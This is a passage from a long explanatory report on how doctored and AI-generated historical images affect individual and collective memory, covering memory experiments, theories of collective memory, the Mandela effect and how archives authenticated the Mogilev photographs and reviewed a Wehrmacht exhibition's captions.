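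It is harder to judge how vivid these leftover memories were. For 30% of the fake actions, participants rated their memory at least two points higher than their belief, compared with 12.5% before the correction. But when Clark and colleagues counted only cases with a memory rating of 7 or 8 and a belief rating of 6 or lower, they found ten among 120 ratings, some of which were for actions people had really performed. On average, memories of the fake actions were no more detailed than memories of the unsuggested ones. After a correction, many people seem to keep a faint memory of the fake action, and a few seem to keep a strong one.

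The sample was small, 18 of the 20 participants were women, and the actions were trivial things that they might have done themselves. Even so, the study is the most direct experimental evidence that correcting a belief can leave the memory in place. It also agrees with the finding by Scoboria and colleagues that suggestion changes beliefs more easily than recollections, so beliefs are easier than memories both to create and to remove.

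A lingering memory of an altered famous photograph may be harmless in itself. Someone who has read a correction of the Tank Man image with an added crowd can still picture the crowd and know that it is false. The memory becomes a problem if the person later forgets the correction but still remembers the picture. Clark and colleagues retested their participants on the same day, which was too soon to find out how often that happens.

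### Notices about AI

Their correction was far more specific than the labels people now see online, which usually state that AI was involved and leave readers to work out whether anything is wrong. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied how errors in AI-written summaries affect people who saw the event themselves. They first had language models summarise videos and found that most of the summaries left out the central event. In 95% of cases the models did not mention that a car had hit a pedestrian, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

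In the experiment, 331 people watched an animated video in which a red car approached a junction with a stop sign or a yield sign, turned and hit a pedestrian. One or two days later, they read a summary that was either accurate or misleading. The researchers told some that AI had written it and others that a person had. On the memory test, people who had read an accurate summary were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who had read a misleading one.

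Whether people thought the author was a human or an AI made no difference, and neither did their familiarity with AI or their trust in it. The gap between the two percentages overstates the damage, because an accurate summary reminds people of the right answer. The fairest comparison would be with people who had read no summary. This problem does not affect the finding about the notice, since people who thought the author was human had seen the same kinds of text as those who thought it was an AI.

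However, the notice did not mention errors, and someone who reads that an AI summarised a video may take this as a guarantee of neutrality. The experiment therefore shows that naming AI as the author is a poor substitute for a warning, but not how well a real warning would have worked. Evidence on warnings for video is also discouraging. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, viewers relied on a deepfake after being warned about it. The study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues cannot settle the question because every participant saw the notice about AI, which may have prevented some mistakes.

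Participants did better when they had something to do. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report on it. False details in some of the reports impaired people's memory of the incident and changed how they perceived it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The researchers tried two safeguards, asking people to look for errors in the report and showing them footage from the officer's body-worn camera.

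Both safeguards largely reduced the damage. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same team more cautiously called the protection partial. These readers knew the incident from an accurate summary, so they had something to check the report against. A reader who knows nothing about the Auschwitz prisoner in a Facebook post could search the caption carefully and still miss its errors. The footage is the more promising model for historical pictures because it gives people the original record as well as a reason to doubt the copy.

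Scepticism alone may do little to protect memory, because people misjudge what influences them. *First Impressions* (2026) reports on participants who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most were sceptical of the summaries and said they relied more on the reviews, yet the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants thought. The study concerned choices, not memory. If the same is true of memory, a label that makes people more sceptical may not help those who are already sceptical and do not realise that the material has affected them.

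### Pictures without a label

Labels also affect how people see unlabelled pictures. If a platform marks some generated images, readers can reasonably conclude that an unmarked one is real. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect and have found it with warnings on false news headlines. The inference is more misleading when platforms label fewer of the generated images. Only eight of the 50 generated videos in Possin's Facebook collection had a platform label, so a user who trusted the labels would have taken the other 42 for genuine footage.

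People who see "AI" notices all day may begin to suspect every old photograph, including genuine ones. Viewers in the *Synthetic Realities* experiment already mistook about a third of real footage for AI. A label can also confuse people if it does not distinguish kinds of alteration. If an archive uses AI to remove scratches from a 1944 photograph and a spammer uses it to create a picture of an invented prisoner, the same "AI" label on both would make the restored photograph seem less trustworthy than it is and the fake one more so.

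Reducing one of these risks increases the other. Marking more pictures makes a missing label more informative, but more harmless edits then carry a mark that readers take as a sign of fakery. More precise labels would reduce both risks. "This portrait does not show the person named" would warn readers about a fake victim, and "scratches removed, nothing added" would help keep them from mistaking a restored archive photo for a fake.

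### Three aims for a label

A label can be meant to change what people believe, to protect what they remember, or to leave a trace that lets somebody check the picture later. The evidence that labels work differs a great deal among these three aims, though designers and lawmakers often treat them as one.

The best experimental evidence for labels concerns their effect on belief. The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, summarises a review of AI-generated misinformation that combined 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants. Labels modestly lowered the credibility of such content on average, but the effect varied widely between studies. Giving people correct information before they saw the falsehood worked most consistently, reducing how accurate they judged it to be by a small to moderate amount. The review also found that people have become more sceptical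 of visual misinformation over time, while more recent studies report that people find AI-generated text more credible.

Giving the correct information first would mean showing people the genuine historical photograph, and telling them what others have done to it, before they see the altered version. Schools and museums can do this for Tank Man or the flag over the Reichstag, but not for thousands of invented victims whose faces nobody has seen before. For those pictures, the correction has to be specific and come with the picture or after it. Nash's vague disclaimer did much less than specific corrections did in other studies. Clark's participants gave up their false beliefs when the researchers named the fake clips, and people who had rated false headlines beside Midjourney pictures believed the headlines about half as much once they knew which ones were false.

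The evidence that labels protect memory is weak, and no one has shown that a notice can keep false images out of people's memories. In the one experiment that measured belief and memory separately before and after a correction, part of the false memory remained even after the most explicit correction possible. Telling people that AI had written a summary did not improve their memory of the accident. Reading critically and watching the original footage helped, but both take time and effort that people scrolling through a feed rarely spend.

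A record that an image was made by a generator remains true even if everyone who sees the image ignores it, and a journalist, an archivist or a piece of software can consult it years later. One reason to keep such records is that people quickly forget this information themselves. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people developed ideas with and without an AI system and were asked a week later where the ideas had come from. People who had worked without AI identified the source of an idea correctly 92.4% of the time. When the idea had come from AI and participants had elaborated it themselves, they were right only 37.7% of the time.

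These people knew at the time that they were using AI, much as a viewer who reads a label knows that AI was used, and many had lost track of it within a week. The comparison is loose because they were remembering their own work, not someone else's picture, but it suggests that a label seen only at the time of viewing will not help much when the person tries to recall the picture later.

A trace is useful only if it stays with the picture. When someone saves an image and uploads it elsewhere, a platform's notice beside the original post doesn't go with it, but a record inside the file might. Such a record would also give the chatbots that mistook the fake picture of Welles Crowther for a real one something to go on besides the picture's appearance.

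A record of this kind can show that a picture is AI-generated, but it cannot provide the photograph that the picture replaced. Some readers of the false police report could watch camera footage of the incident. Anyone correcting the portrait of Helena Waterman-de Jong needs the grainy original from the Auschwitz Memorial and good reason to trust that it shows her.

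## How communities come to share a memory

The experiments on doctored and AI-generated pictures tested people individually, but memorial staff who warn that fake pictures reshape memory are worried about collective memory. Sociologists were debating how communities come to share a version of the past long before AI-generated images existed.

### Remembering in company

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs made collective memory a subject of research in 1925 with *The Social Frameworks of Memory*. He argued that people always remember with the help of others. They experience most events with other people, who later remind them what happened. They also learn from others the words, dates and ideas they use to organize their experience. Halbwachs called these social frameworks. Erll (2011), in *The Invention of Cultural Memory*, gives the example of Robinson Crusoe, who was alone on his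 island but still thought in the English middle-class ways he had learned in his youth.

These frameworks help explain why a picture can be an icon in one place and mean nothing in another. For her book *The People's Republic of Amnesia* (2014), the journalist Louisa Lim showed the Tank Man photograph to 100 students in Beijing, and only 15 recognised it. The Chinese government had kept the picture out of schools and newspapers, so most of the students had no framework to fit it into.

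Some of Halbwachs's colleagues objected, including the historian Marc Bloch, who accused him of attributing to groups what happens only in individual minds. Halbwachs answered that a group's memory exists only in the memories of its members, each of whom sees the shared past from a particular position in a family, religion, class or other group.

Erll finds two separate ideas in Maurice Halbwachs's work, that society shapes what each individual remembers and that groups create shared versions of the past through conversation, media and institutions. An altered picture could affect one without the other. Millions of people might remember crowds beside the Tiananmen tanks while every textbook and museum still showed the empty avenue, or a museum might hang a false picture that few visitors remembered.

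Halbwachs did not think collective memory was accurate to begin with. In his view, a group keeps whatever fits its self-image and present interests, and rebuilds the past from earlier reconstructions that had already changed it. On this view, an altered picture is more likely to enter a group's memory if it flatters the group. The AI-generated scenes of grateful prisoners greeting Allied soldiers would fit this pattern, since they were aimed almost entirely at English speakers.

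### Living memory and the archive

Halbwachs was writing mainly about memories that people pass on by talking, which the Egyptologist Jan Assmann calls communicative memory. In *Communicative and Cultural Memory*, Assmann puts its limit at about 80 years, the span of three generations who know each other. His earlier essay, *Collective Memory and Cultural Identity*, allows 100 years at most. Anything older survives only as what he calls cultural memory, in texts, rituals, monuments and images. Unlike communicative memory, it depends on specialists such as priests, teachers and scholars.

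The anthropologist Jan Vansina found that the African societies he studied knew a great deal about recent times and about their origins, but little about the period in between. He named this period the floating gap, and it moved forward with each generation. In societies with writing, Assmann says, the past before the gap consists of the dates in schoolbooks and on monuments.

By this reckoning, memory of the Holocaust is crossing the gap now. Allied soldiers liberated the last camps in 1945, 81 years ago. In 2013, Assmann already saw the main problem as turning survivors' memories into durable forms that later generations can use. Spammers are inventing victims just as the people who could contradict them are dying. Memory of the 1989 crackdown will reach the same point around 2069.

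Aleida Assmann, a literary scholar and Jan Assmann's wife, divides cultural memory into the archive, which a society merely stores, and the canon, which it uses. Most photographs from 1944 lie in boxes or databases, while teachers, editors and curators show a few dozen over and over. Items can move between the two, as when a historian finds a forgotten negative and a newspaper prints it. She notes in *Canon and Archive* (2010) that cultures without writing can have an active memory but no archive, because they leave few relics to accumulate.

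Stalin's retouchers wanted the earlier picture gone. Spammers who replace Helena Waterman-de Jong's photograph with AI-generated images leave the original in the archive, but their images compete with it for use. This damage is easier to repair, provided somebody fetches the original and people look at it.

### Why some photographs become icons

Very few photographs enter the canon. In *No Caption Needed* (2007), the American rhetoric scholars Robert Hariman and John Louis Lucaites studied some that have, including the flag-raising on Iwo Jima, the Kent State photograph and Tank Man. They define an iconic photograph as one that people widely recognise and remember, understand to represent a historically significant event, respond to with strong emotion, and reproduce across many media and genres.

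Hariman and Lucaites argue that an iconic photograph shows a simple, dramatic scene in which viewers can recognise how citizens behave towards each other and the state. News value explains little of its fame, since newspapers print thousands of informative pictures that nobody remembers. Because viewers recognise the scene, cartoonists, advertisers and protesters can copy it and expect their audience to understand. The AI selfie of Tank Man, for example, works as a joke only for people who know the original. On this account, altered copies are a normal part of how people use an icon.

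An unaltered iconic image can also narrow what people remember. Hariman and Lucaites argue that Tank Man appealed to Western viewers partly because it shows one individual facing an authoritarian state, which suits liberal ideas, but that it leaves out the mass movement that had filled Beijing for weeks.

Conventional gestures may also help fakes feel familiar. Erll describes how the art historian Aby Warburg traced gestures of extreme emotion from ancient art to Renaissance painting. He called them pathos formulas and believed that they stored emotional energy and could release it centuries later. AI-generated scenes of prisoners clasping hands and embracing liberators use equally conventional gestures. If viewers respond to the gesture, a new picture could have some of an icon's emotional force the first time they see it, though nobody has tested this.

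### Errors that pass between people

Theories of collective memory do little to explain how one person's mistake spreads to another. Psychologists have studied this by having people recall things together. In the experiment that introduced the phrase "social contagion of memory", a volunteer and a partner who was secretly working for the researchers looked at six household scenes for 15 or 60 seconds each. The two then took turns naming objects they had seen, and the partner slipped in a few that had not been there. Some were likely to be found in the scene, such as a toaster in a kitchen, and others were less likely, such as oven mitts.

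When the volunteers later listed the objects on their own, they included the objects their partner had invented more often than people who had not heard them. The effect was stronger for objects that people would expect in the scene and for scenes the volunteers had seen for only 15 seconds. People also expect to see a crowd at a protest, and when scrolling through a feed they look at a picture for far less than 15 seconds.

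In *Explorations in the social contagion of memory* (2002), volunteers still adopted another person's errors after researchers warned them that the person's answers might give them false memories. They also did so when researchers tested them on where each item had come from. People therefore seem to absorb errors from a companion despite a general warning, much as viewers in Nash's experiments absorbed them from pictures marked as fake.

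One partner can mislead one volunteer, but that doesn't show whether a whole group will come to agree. Coman, Momennejad and colleagues examined this question in *Mnemonic convergence in social networks*, using 14 communities of ten people. Each person studied the same information and wrote down what they remembered. They then chatted by computer with three other members, one at a time, and wrote down their memories again.

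After the chats, members of a community had more in common in both what they remembered and what they had forgotten. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How Collective Memories Are Created*, agreement was greater when conversations linked the whole group than when people talked mostly within small subgroups. Coman and colleagues concluded that agreement between pairs adds up to a memory that the community shares. Earlier research helps explain how this happens, as conversation can strengthen some memories and weaken others, and so bring the speakers' recollections closer together.

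People who come to share a memory may agree on something true or something false. In *Social Network Structure Shapes the Formation of True and False Memories*, Valle, Krizovenska and colleagues (2025) used the same design to test which would happen. Their 170 participants, in 17 groups of ten, studied ten lists of words, each related to a word missing from the list. One list included "wind", "breathe" and "fresh" but not "air", and people often remember such a missing word as if they had seen it. After three five-minute chats, participants recalled more of the real words and more of the missing ones, so conversation spread both true and false memories.

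Groups in which everyone was loosely connected seemed to gain more false memories, and groups split into two tight clusters seemed to gain more true ones. Both differences fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056 and 0.053). Valle and colleagues also concluded that the tight clusters converged more on true memories, whereas Coman's team found more convergence in the groups without clusters. Valle's team used word lists, unlike the earlier study, and nobody has yet established in which kind of network people generally misremember more.

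Deliberate planting looks harder in light of *Propagation of Health Information in Networked Communities* (Enz and Coman, 2020), which traced what particular individuals, called seeds, contributed through chains of conversations. The groups converged, but the seeds had minimal influence on what they converged on. Timing may also matter. *Bridge ties bind collective memories* reports that a network reaches more agreement when the people who link its clusters talk early in the sequence of conversations. A platform algorithm that shows one post to many separate groups on the same day might act as such a link, but these experiments used conversations between strangers in groups of ten, not social media feeds.

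### Ten years after 11 September

Laboratory groups last about an hour. *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015) is the best record of a real community's memory over a decade. In several American cities, 2,117 people filled in a questionnaire about the attacks within about ten days of 11 September 2001. The researchers questioned people again after 11, 35 and 119 months, and 202 answered all four times.

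The questionnaire covered people's memories of hearing the news, such as where they were and who told them, and their memories of public facts, such as how many planes the hijackers had taken.

After 11 months, people's accounts of their own circumstances matched their first accounts only 63% of the time, and after ten years the figure was still about 60%. Their confidence stayed above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. They also tended to repeat their errors. One participant wrote in the first week that they had heard the news from the *Today* show, but in each later survey remembered a girl coming into the dorm room to tell them.

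Errors about public facts changed differently over time. The table gives the average accuracy score out of 100 for four facts. It splits the answers about President George W. Bush by whether people had seen Michael Moore's documentary *Fahrenheit 9/11*.

| Public fact | First survey | 11 months | 35 months | 119 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of planes | 95 | 89 | 86 | 88 |
| Crash sites | 95 | 94 | 90 | 89 |
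| Where Bush was (saw the film) | 89 | 59 | 90 | 87 |
| Where Bush was (did not see it) | 90 | 62 | 80 | 80 |
| Names of the airlines | 88 | 75 | 59 | 56 |

Most accounts of September 11 mention the planes and the crash sites, so people who got them wrong usually got them right in the next survey. Fewer accounts mention the airlines, and memory for them kept declining. Memory of Bush's location also declined until Michael Moore's *Fahrenheit 9/11* came out, about three months before the third survey. The film includes a lengthy shot of Bush in a classroom just after an aide whispered the news to him. Among people who had been wrong at 11 months, 73% of those who saw the film were right at 35 months, compared with 54% of those who had not seen it.

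The improvement among people who never saw Moore's film is the most informative result for collective memory. Television programmes and newspapers replayed and discussed the scene, so the correction reached many people who had not seen it in the cinema. The *New York Times* mentioned *United 93*, a 2006 film about one of the hijacked flights, only eight times in the week after its release, compared with 27 times for Moore's film. Among the 29 participants who saw *United 93*, the share who recalled that United Airlines was involved rose from 59% to 76%. Recall did not improve among those who had not seen it.

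People chose whether to see these films, so some other difference between viewers and non-viewers might explain part of the gain. This seems unlikely for Moore's film, because the two groups had scored almost the same before it came out. The sample is a bigger limitation. Only one in ten of the original respondents stayed to the end, two-thirds placed themselves on the left, and people who answer a 17-page questionnaire four times probably follow the news more closely than most.

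The study concerned errors that people made on their own, and both films reminded them of something true. A film that placed Bush somewhere else might have spread just as well. Hirst and colleagues did not test that, but their results suggest that a public error lasts if nobody has a reason to mention the correct detail.

### Wrong versions that hardly anyone has published

In 2009 Fiona Broome, who describes herself as a paranormal researcher, discovered that many other people shared her memory of Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, though he died in 2013. Internet users began to call such shared errors the Mandela effect. In *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories*, Deepasri Prasad and Wilma Bainbridge studied its visual form, in which many people remember the same wrong version of a familiar picture.

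Researchers showed 100 adults three versions of each of 40 logos and cartoon or film characters, one correct and two altered, and asked them to pick the real one. For seven of the 40, the most popular choice was a wrong version. In these versions, the Monopoly man had a monocle, Curious George had a tail and the Fruit of the Loom logo had a horn of plenty. In *New study seeks to explain the Mandela Effect*, published in The Conversation, the researchers say that about a third of participants or fewer chose correctly on these seven, and that people were confident in their answers and considered the pictures familiar.

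Transparent Replications' *Report #8* repeated the experiment with 389 people in 2024. It confirmed all seven and added an eighth, Tom from *Tom and Jerry*. It also corrected a statistical error in the original paper. Without that error, the result for Waldo, the hidden figure in the *Where's Waldo?* books, would not have been significant in the first sample.

People may have seen the wrong versions in parodies or fan art and remembered those. To test this, Prasad and Bainbridge collected 100 pictures of each of the seven icons from Google. The Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Memory Distortions Paint a Picture of the Past That Never Was* reports the results. The table compares them with the choices people made in the replication, using percentages inferred from its published test statistics.

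| Icon | Chose the popular wrong version | Chose the correct version | Online pictures with the wrong detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-3PO | 70% | 22% | 24% |
| Curious George | 70% | 28% | 0% |
| Volkswagen logo | 65% | 29% | 18% |
| Waldo | 58% | 33% | 28% |
| Fruit of the Loom logo | 55% | 40% | 0% |
| Monopoly man | 54% | 43% | 0% |
| Pikachu | 53% | 25% | under 5% |

Exposure to wrong versions might contribute to the errors about C-3PO, the *Star Wars* robot, whom people remember with two gold legs when one is silver. Half of the pictures in a Google search did not show his legs, so people may also have assumed that they matched. But as many people wrongly remembered Curious George with a tail, and none of the 100 pictures of him showed one. A Google search is an imperfect record of what people saw as children, and one or two in every hundred pictures online could still show a tail. Even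 so, exposure to wrong versions can't be the general explanation.

People can't simply be filling in what they expect to see, either. In *The Mandela effect tricks our brains with false memories* (Wells, 2025), Bainbridge points out that hardly anyone sees a horn of plenty in daily life, yet participants preferred a version with one to a version with the fruit on a plate. In another test, 60 people inspected the correct picture and still often chose the wrong one minutes later. Prasad and Bainbridge think different pictures may mislead people for different reasons.

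This finding shows that a picture can be everywhere in its correct form while most people remember a detail wrongly. It also shows that thousands of people can share a visual error that no forger caused, so a survey that found many people remembering crowds beside the tanks would not prove that they had seen a doctored photograph. But these errors concern details that nobody needs to know or is taught, such as a monkey's missing tail, and people may well remember the central subject of a historical photograph much better.

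### Seeing the same picture again

Repetition affects both what people remember of a picture and whether they think it is real. In *Does repetition increase the credibility of AI-generated images?*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) showed participants a mixture of genuine and AI-generated images. They later showed some of these again among new ones and asked whether each depicted something real. Participants judged the repeated images more credible than the new ones, whether the images were genuine or AI-generated.

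Psychologists already knew this effect from written and spoken statements, and Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* describes the study as the first to show it with images. The effect was stronger among participants who generally doubted the images. Grinfeld, who led the study, suggests that cautious people may rely more on repetition. People who already believed most of the images may also have had less room to believe them more.

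The result is about credibility, not memory of an event, and the researchers leave open why it happens. Repetition benefits genuine images as much as fakes. Printing the real Tank Man photograph every June helps it in the same way that reposting a fake helps the fake, so the version people see more often has the advantage.

### From one viewer to a society

An altered picture would change collective memory if it reached many people repeatedly, left a lasting impression, gave its viewers the same wrong idea and received little correction. The evidence for these conditions varies a good deal.

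A few items, such as the most popular "history POV" video, reach an enormous audience, but most reach very few people. View counts also include repeat views by the same person, and people in different countries have different memories to change. A handful of altered pictures could therefore plausibly reach enough people to change a shared memory, but most are unlikely to.

Grinfeld and colleagues repeated the same image, but the people who invent Holocaust victims make a new picture for nearly every post, sometimes several for one invented name, so readers rarely see any one picture often enough for it to become familiar. The same types of scene do recur, though. Someone who sees fifty different pictures of prisoners sharing bread might come to think that this was ordinary life in a camp, without remembering any of the fifty. That effect would be harder to detect than a false memory of one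 photograph, and no experiment has tested for it.

The 9/11 study shows that people's errors about their own day can last ten years, but those errors did not come from pictures. The experiments on doctored historical photographs ended within minutes. Aileen Oeberst, a psychologist who studies false memories, told Wells that people forget the source of information sooner than the information itself, but researchers agree that they still need long-term studies.

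People who see the same altered photograph have a reason to remember the same false detail, and Coman's experiments suggest that talking about it would make their memories more alike. Thousands of different generated scenes don't give viewers a common detail to remember. A few people who start with a particular version also seem to have little influence on what the group ends up remembering, which is another reason to doubt that such scenes would produce a shared memory.

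Whether a false memory gets corrected depends on whether retellings include the detail. The 9/11 study suggests that the public will keep getting the main facts of a famous event right, because every retelling includes them. In the case of Tank Man, the main fact is that a lone man stopped a column of tanks. People are much less protected from errors about details that retellings leave out, such as how many people stood nearby. An obscure victim's story may not be retold at all.

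Memorials cannot easily fill that gap, because they depend on the same search engines and feeds as the people who make the fakes. Makhortykh (2026) argues in *The Mnemonic Paradox* that algorithms do not necessarily favour the memorials' pages and that chatbots answer questions without sending users to them. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Germany, 18.6% of American respondents and 12.7% of German ones said they had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust.

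### An example with invented numbers

Multiplying these conditions together, here with invented numbers, shows how much the result depends on how many people see an image and how many are later corrected. Suppose a country has ten million adults, and somebody posts an altered photograph of a well-known event. Of the people who see it, 20% form a false belief because of it. A year later, half of them still hold that belief, and for every five who do, one more person has picked it up in conversation. Teachers, journalists and others then correct some share of all these people.

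If 5% of adults see the picture, 500,000 people see it and 100,000 of them form the false belief. Half of those, 50,000, still hold it after a year, and conversation raises the number to 60,000. If corrections reach 90% of them and always work, 6,000 people still hold the belief. The table repeats the calculation for a picture that 60% of adults see, and for corrections that reach only 10%.

| Adults who see the picture | Corrections reach 90% | Corrections reach 10% |
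|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,000 | 54,000 |
| 60% | 72,000 | 648,000 |

The largest of the four results is 108 times the smallest, although the picture has the same effect on each viewer in every case. An experiment that measured only that effect could not show which case applies. Good correction can also make up for wide reach. The well-corrected picture that most of the country saw leaves 72,000 people with a false belief, not many more than the 54,000 left by the obscure picture that hardly anyone corrected.

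Even in the worst case, 6.5% of adults would be mistaken, which is widespread but too few to make the error the country's shared memory. But a fake that reaches so few people that it barely affects how a famous event is remembered can still dominate the memory of a little-known person. Suppose the obscure picture shows an invented face for a real prisoner, and only 20,000 people have ever seen her genuine photograph. The 54,000 people who believe the fake would outnumber them by almost three to one.

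The calculation treats each step as independent, but corrections may be least likely to reach the people who see the most fakes. It also ignores repeated viewing and people who reject the correction, both of which would make the true numbers higher. Corrections that prevent the belief from forming at all would make them lower.

### Why the originals may hold their own

There are good reasons to think collective memory is sturdier than warnings about altered images suggest. Editors, teachers and documentary makers constantly reproduce iconic photographs, especially on anniversaries, and each appearance refreshes people's memory of the original and makes it more credible. Schools and museums also teach the story behind the picture. For a pupil who has learned why a man stood in front of the tanks near Tiananmen Square, an altered version would have to contradict both the image and the story.

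Film history also gives reason for calm. Sergei Eisenstein's *October* (1928) shows a great crowd storming the Winter Palace in Petrograd. The Bolsheviks' capture of the building was much smaller, but publishers have used stills from the film as though they were photographs of the event. Historians know this, and any student can find it out. Popular history has taken in a hundred years of invented dialogue, misplaced battles and flattering biographies, and people can still correct these errors.

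But invented scenes can have serious effects before corrections arrive. *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) presented the Ku Klux Klan as heroes of the years after the American Civil War, and a new Klan, founded the same year, used the film to recruit members. Millions of people saw the same scenes, talked about them, and heard few people in authority contradict them, which is not the case for most altered pictures.

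One altered version of a famous photograph, repeated for years, endangers a society's memory more than thousands of forgettable fakes that together get the same number of views. Famous photographs are also the easiest to defend, because so many copies of the original exist. An altered photograph is harder to correct when the original was never famous and only an archive can supply it.

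## How archives establish that an image is authentic

An archive that corrects a fake by producing the original has to show that the original is authentic. Scholars faced the same problem with medieval charters, many of which were forged, and in the seventeenth century they began to develop methods for exposing the forgeries. Archivists apply much the same methods to photographs, and they spend more time tracing where a picture has been kept than examining it closely.

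### Authentic, reliable and accurate

People who call an old photograph "real" may mean several things, two of which the archival scholar Luciana Duranti distinguished in *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995). A record is authentic if it is the document it is presented as and nobody has altered or replaced it since its maker finished it. It is reliable if people can treat it as standing for the fact it records, which depends on whether its maker was in a position to know that fact, made the record soon after the event and followed a set procedure.

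Accuracy, meaning whether the content is correct, is a third question. Duranti directed InterPARES, a series of international research projects. In her slides for a 2007 talk, *The Reliability, Accuracy and Authenticity of Digital Records*, she described its goal as helping people create accurate and reliable digital records and then preserve them in authentic form.

Archives can protect only a record's authenticity. Its accuracy and reliability depend on how it was made, and an archivist who receives it decades later cannot improve them. As Duranti points out, proving that a record is authentic doesn't make it any more reliable than it was when it was created.

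Whether an image is authentic also depends on what someone claims it is. The canal photograph without Yezhov is a fake if a publisher presents it as the scene in 1937, but it is an authentic example of Soviet retouching. Yevgeny Khaldei did take the flag photograph on the Reichstag, but a caption that dates the scene to the night of 30 April would be inaccurate.

Archivists mostly judge only whether a source is authentic. In *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from a working group led by the Library of Congress, Murray and Sternfeld (2026) leave it to researchers and subject experts to judge whether a source's content is true.

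### Two photographs from Mogilev

Examining the object itself is enough to expose a careless forgery. One letter, supposedly by Roland Freisler, president of the Nazi People's Court, had the case number 7684 for 1944. The highest number archivists can find in that series for that year is 521.

Detecting better forgeries requires research into where the record came from. By 1999 an expert commissioned by the authorities in a German criminal case had declared two photographs from Mogilev, in Belarus, to be manipulated. They show Jewish men doing forced labour for the German army in July 1941. The expert claimed that somebody had later copied at least one white star into each picture, but had examined only large prints. Wolf Buchmann, a senior archivist at the German Federal Archives, which holds the films, reconstructed their history. In *Und an den Fotos entzündete sich die Kritik*, Arani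 (2002) uses Buchmann's work to show that historians can test photographs with the same established methods they use for written documents.

An archivist can begin with the accession papers, the archive's record of when material arrived, who it came from and what came with it. The Mogilev films came to the Federal Archives from Washington in 1962. They belong to a collection of more than a million pictures taken by the propaganda companies, army units of reporters and photographers.

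Archivists next look for the negative or, failing that, the earliest surviving print. Adding a star to a print does not change the negative, so comparing the two exposes the addition. Arani considers this the most dependable of Buchmann's checks because it also works for pictures whose paperwork is lost. The Federal Archives has three films from Mogilev, with 104 frames.

Several independent records identify the photographer as Rudolf Kessler of Propaganda Company 689. Archivists can trace his name through the writing on the 1941 negative sleeves, a print from the time, army files and his personnel records. A forger would have had to make all these records agree.

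The press office in Berlin chose which prints newspapers could use and sent them, already captioned, to picture agencies. One print from Kessler's series went to the publisher Scherl with a caption claiming that Soviet Jews were learning to work and that the Soviets had burned the city themselves. After the war the East German news agency ADN acquired the print and offered the picture with a new caption about the persecution of Jews, but left the old one on the back. Archivists keep every version of a caption because each is evidence of how someone wanted viewers to understand the picture.

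The other frames on the films show that the stars are authentic. In the first ten frames, men sit on the ground and fasten large white stars to their clothes. The disputed pictures are frames 16 and 26, from the next sequence, in which the men line up and receive brooms and shovels. Anyone who faked the stars would also have had to fake the earlier scene of the men putting them on.

Comparing a photograph with the place it shows can correct a long-accepted caption. For decades people knew one photograph of an execution as "The Last Jew in Vinnitsa". In Ynetnews' *AI-generated Holocaust images pose a new threat to historical truth* (2026), Tobias Ebbrecht-Hartmann of the Hebrew University describes how the historian Jürgen Matthäus identified the location as the fortress at Berdychiv, another Ukrainian town, and the date as 28 July 1941. Matthäus used AI software that finds patterns in existing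 images rather than generating new ones.

Custody is the chain of people and institutions that have held a record. During the war, the Berlin press office moved its picture archive north to the town of Templin to protect it from bombing. In late April 1945, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, ordered the head of the office, Dietrich Evers, to destroy the pictures, but Evers sent the negatives south in two lorries. One got stuck in Gotha and its load disappeared. American troops seized the other in Bavaria and took its contents to Washington. Public authorities therefore held the surviving films throughout, which archivists call unbroken custody. A forger would have needed access to both these films and the Scherl print in East Berlin.

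Digital copies also need a checksum, a short string of characters that a program calculates from all the data in a file. Changing even one pixel produces a different string, so archivists recalculate the checksum at intervals and compare it with the earlier one. The National Digital Stewardship Alliance, an American network of archives and libraries, includes basic checksums in the first of its four levels of digital preservation. Higher levels add regular checks when files move, records of those checks, and repairs.

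A checksum can reveal only changes made after it was first calculated. It also can't verify a resized copy, because resizing changes the file even if the picture looks the same. Murray and Sternfeld describe this as a general weakness of archival provenance, which stays accurate inside the repository but is usually missing from the copies people share.

The Mogilev pictures are clearly authentic. Kessler was there, so he could know what he photographed, but he worked for a propaganda unit and chose scenes that served it. His superiors issued a false caption. A historian can use the pictures only by treating their authenticity, Kessler's choice of scenes and the accuracy of the caption as separate matters.

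### An exhibition closed over its captions

The Mogilev photographs also appeared in a travelling exhibition on the crimes of the German army between 1941 and 1944. The exhibition became the best-known public case of mistakes with archival photographs. The Hamburg Institute for Social Research opened it in March 1995, and by November 1999 more than 850,000 people had seen it in 33 German and Austrian cities. Its 1,433 photographs were meant to show that ordinary soldiers had taken part in wartime atrocities, which many Germans had blamed only on the SS and special units. Most of the photographs taken by soldiers were private snapshots.

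In 1999 two historians disputed what the exhibition's photographs showed. Bogdan Musial argued that at least nine of them showed victims of the NKVD, the Soviet secret police. Krisztián Ungváry claimed that German soldiers were the perpetrators in only 10% of the exhibition's atrocity pictures. The error Musial described was easy to make. Retreating NKVD units shot prisoners in several towns in the summer of 1941, and German soldiers who arrived days later photographed the bodies, so a picture of soldiers standing over corpses does not show who killed them.

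Jan Philipp Reemtsma, the institute's director, closed the exhibition and asked independent historians to review it. According to Times Higher Education's *Photo fury hits war tour*, he said the loss of credibility might damage the exhibition's whole argument. The institute also postponed a tour due to open in New York.

The commission had seven German members and one American, according to RFE/RL (2000). Its members checked whether the exhibition's claims agreed with current research, whether its sources were genuine, and what those sources were worth as evidence. They published their report in November 2000, and Arani summarises the findings on the photographs:

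- About a dozen pictures showed crimes by Hungarian or Finnish soldiers.
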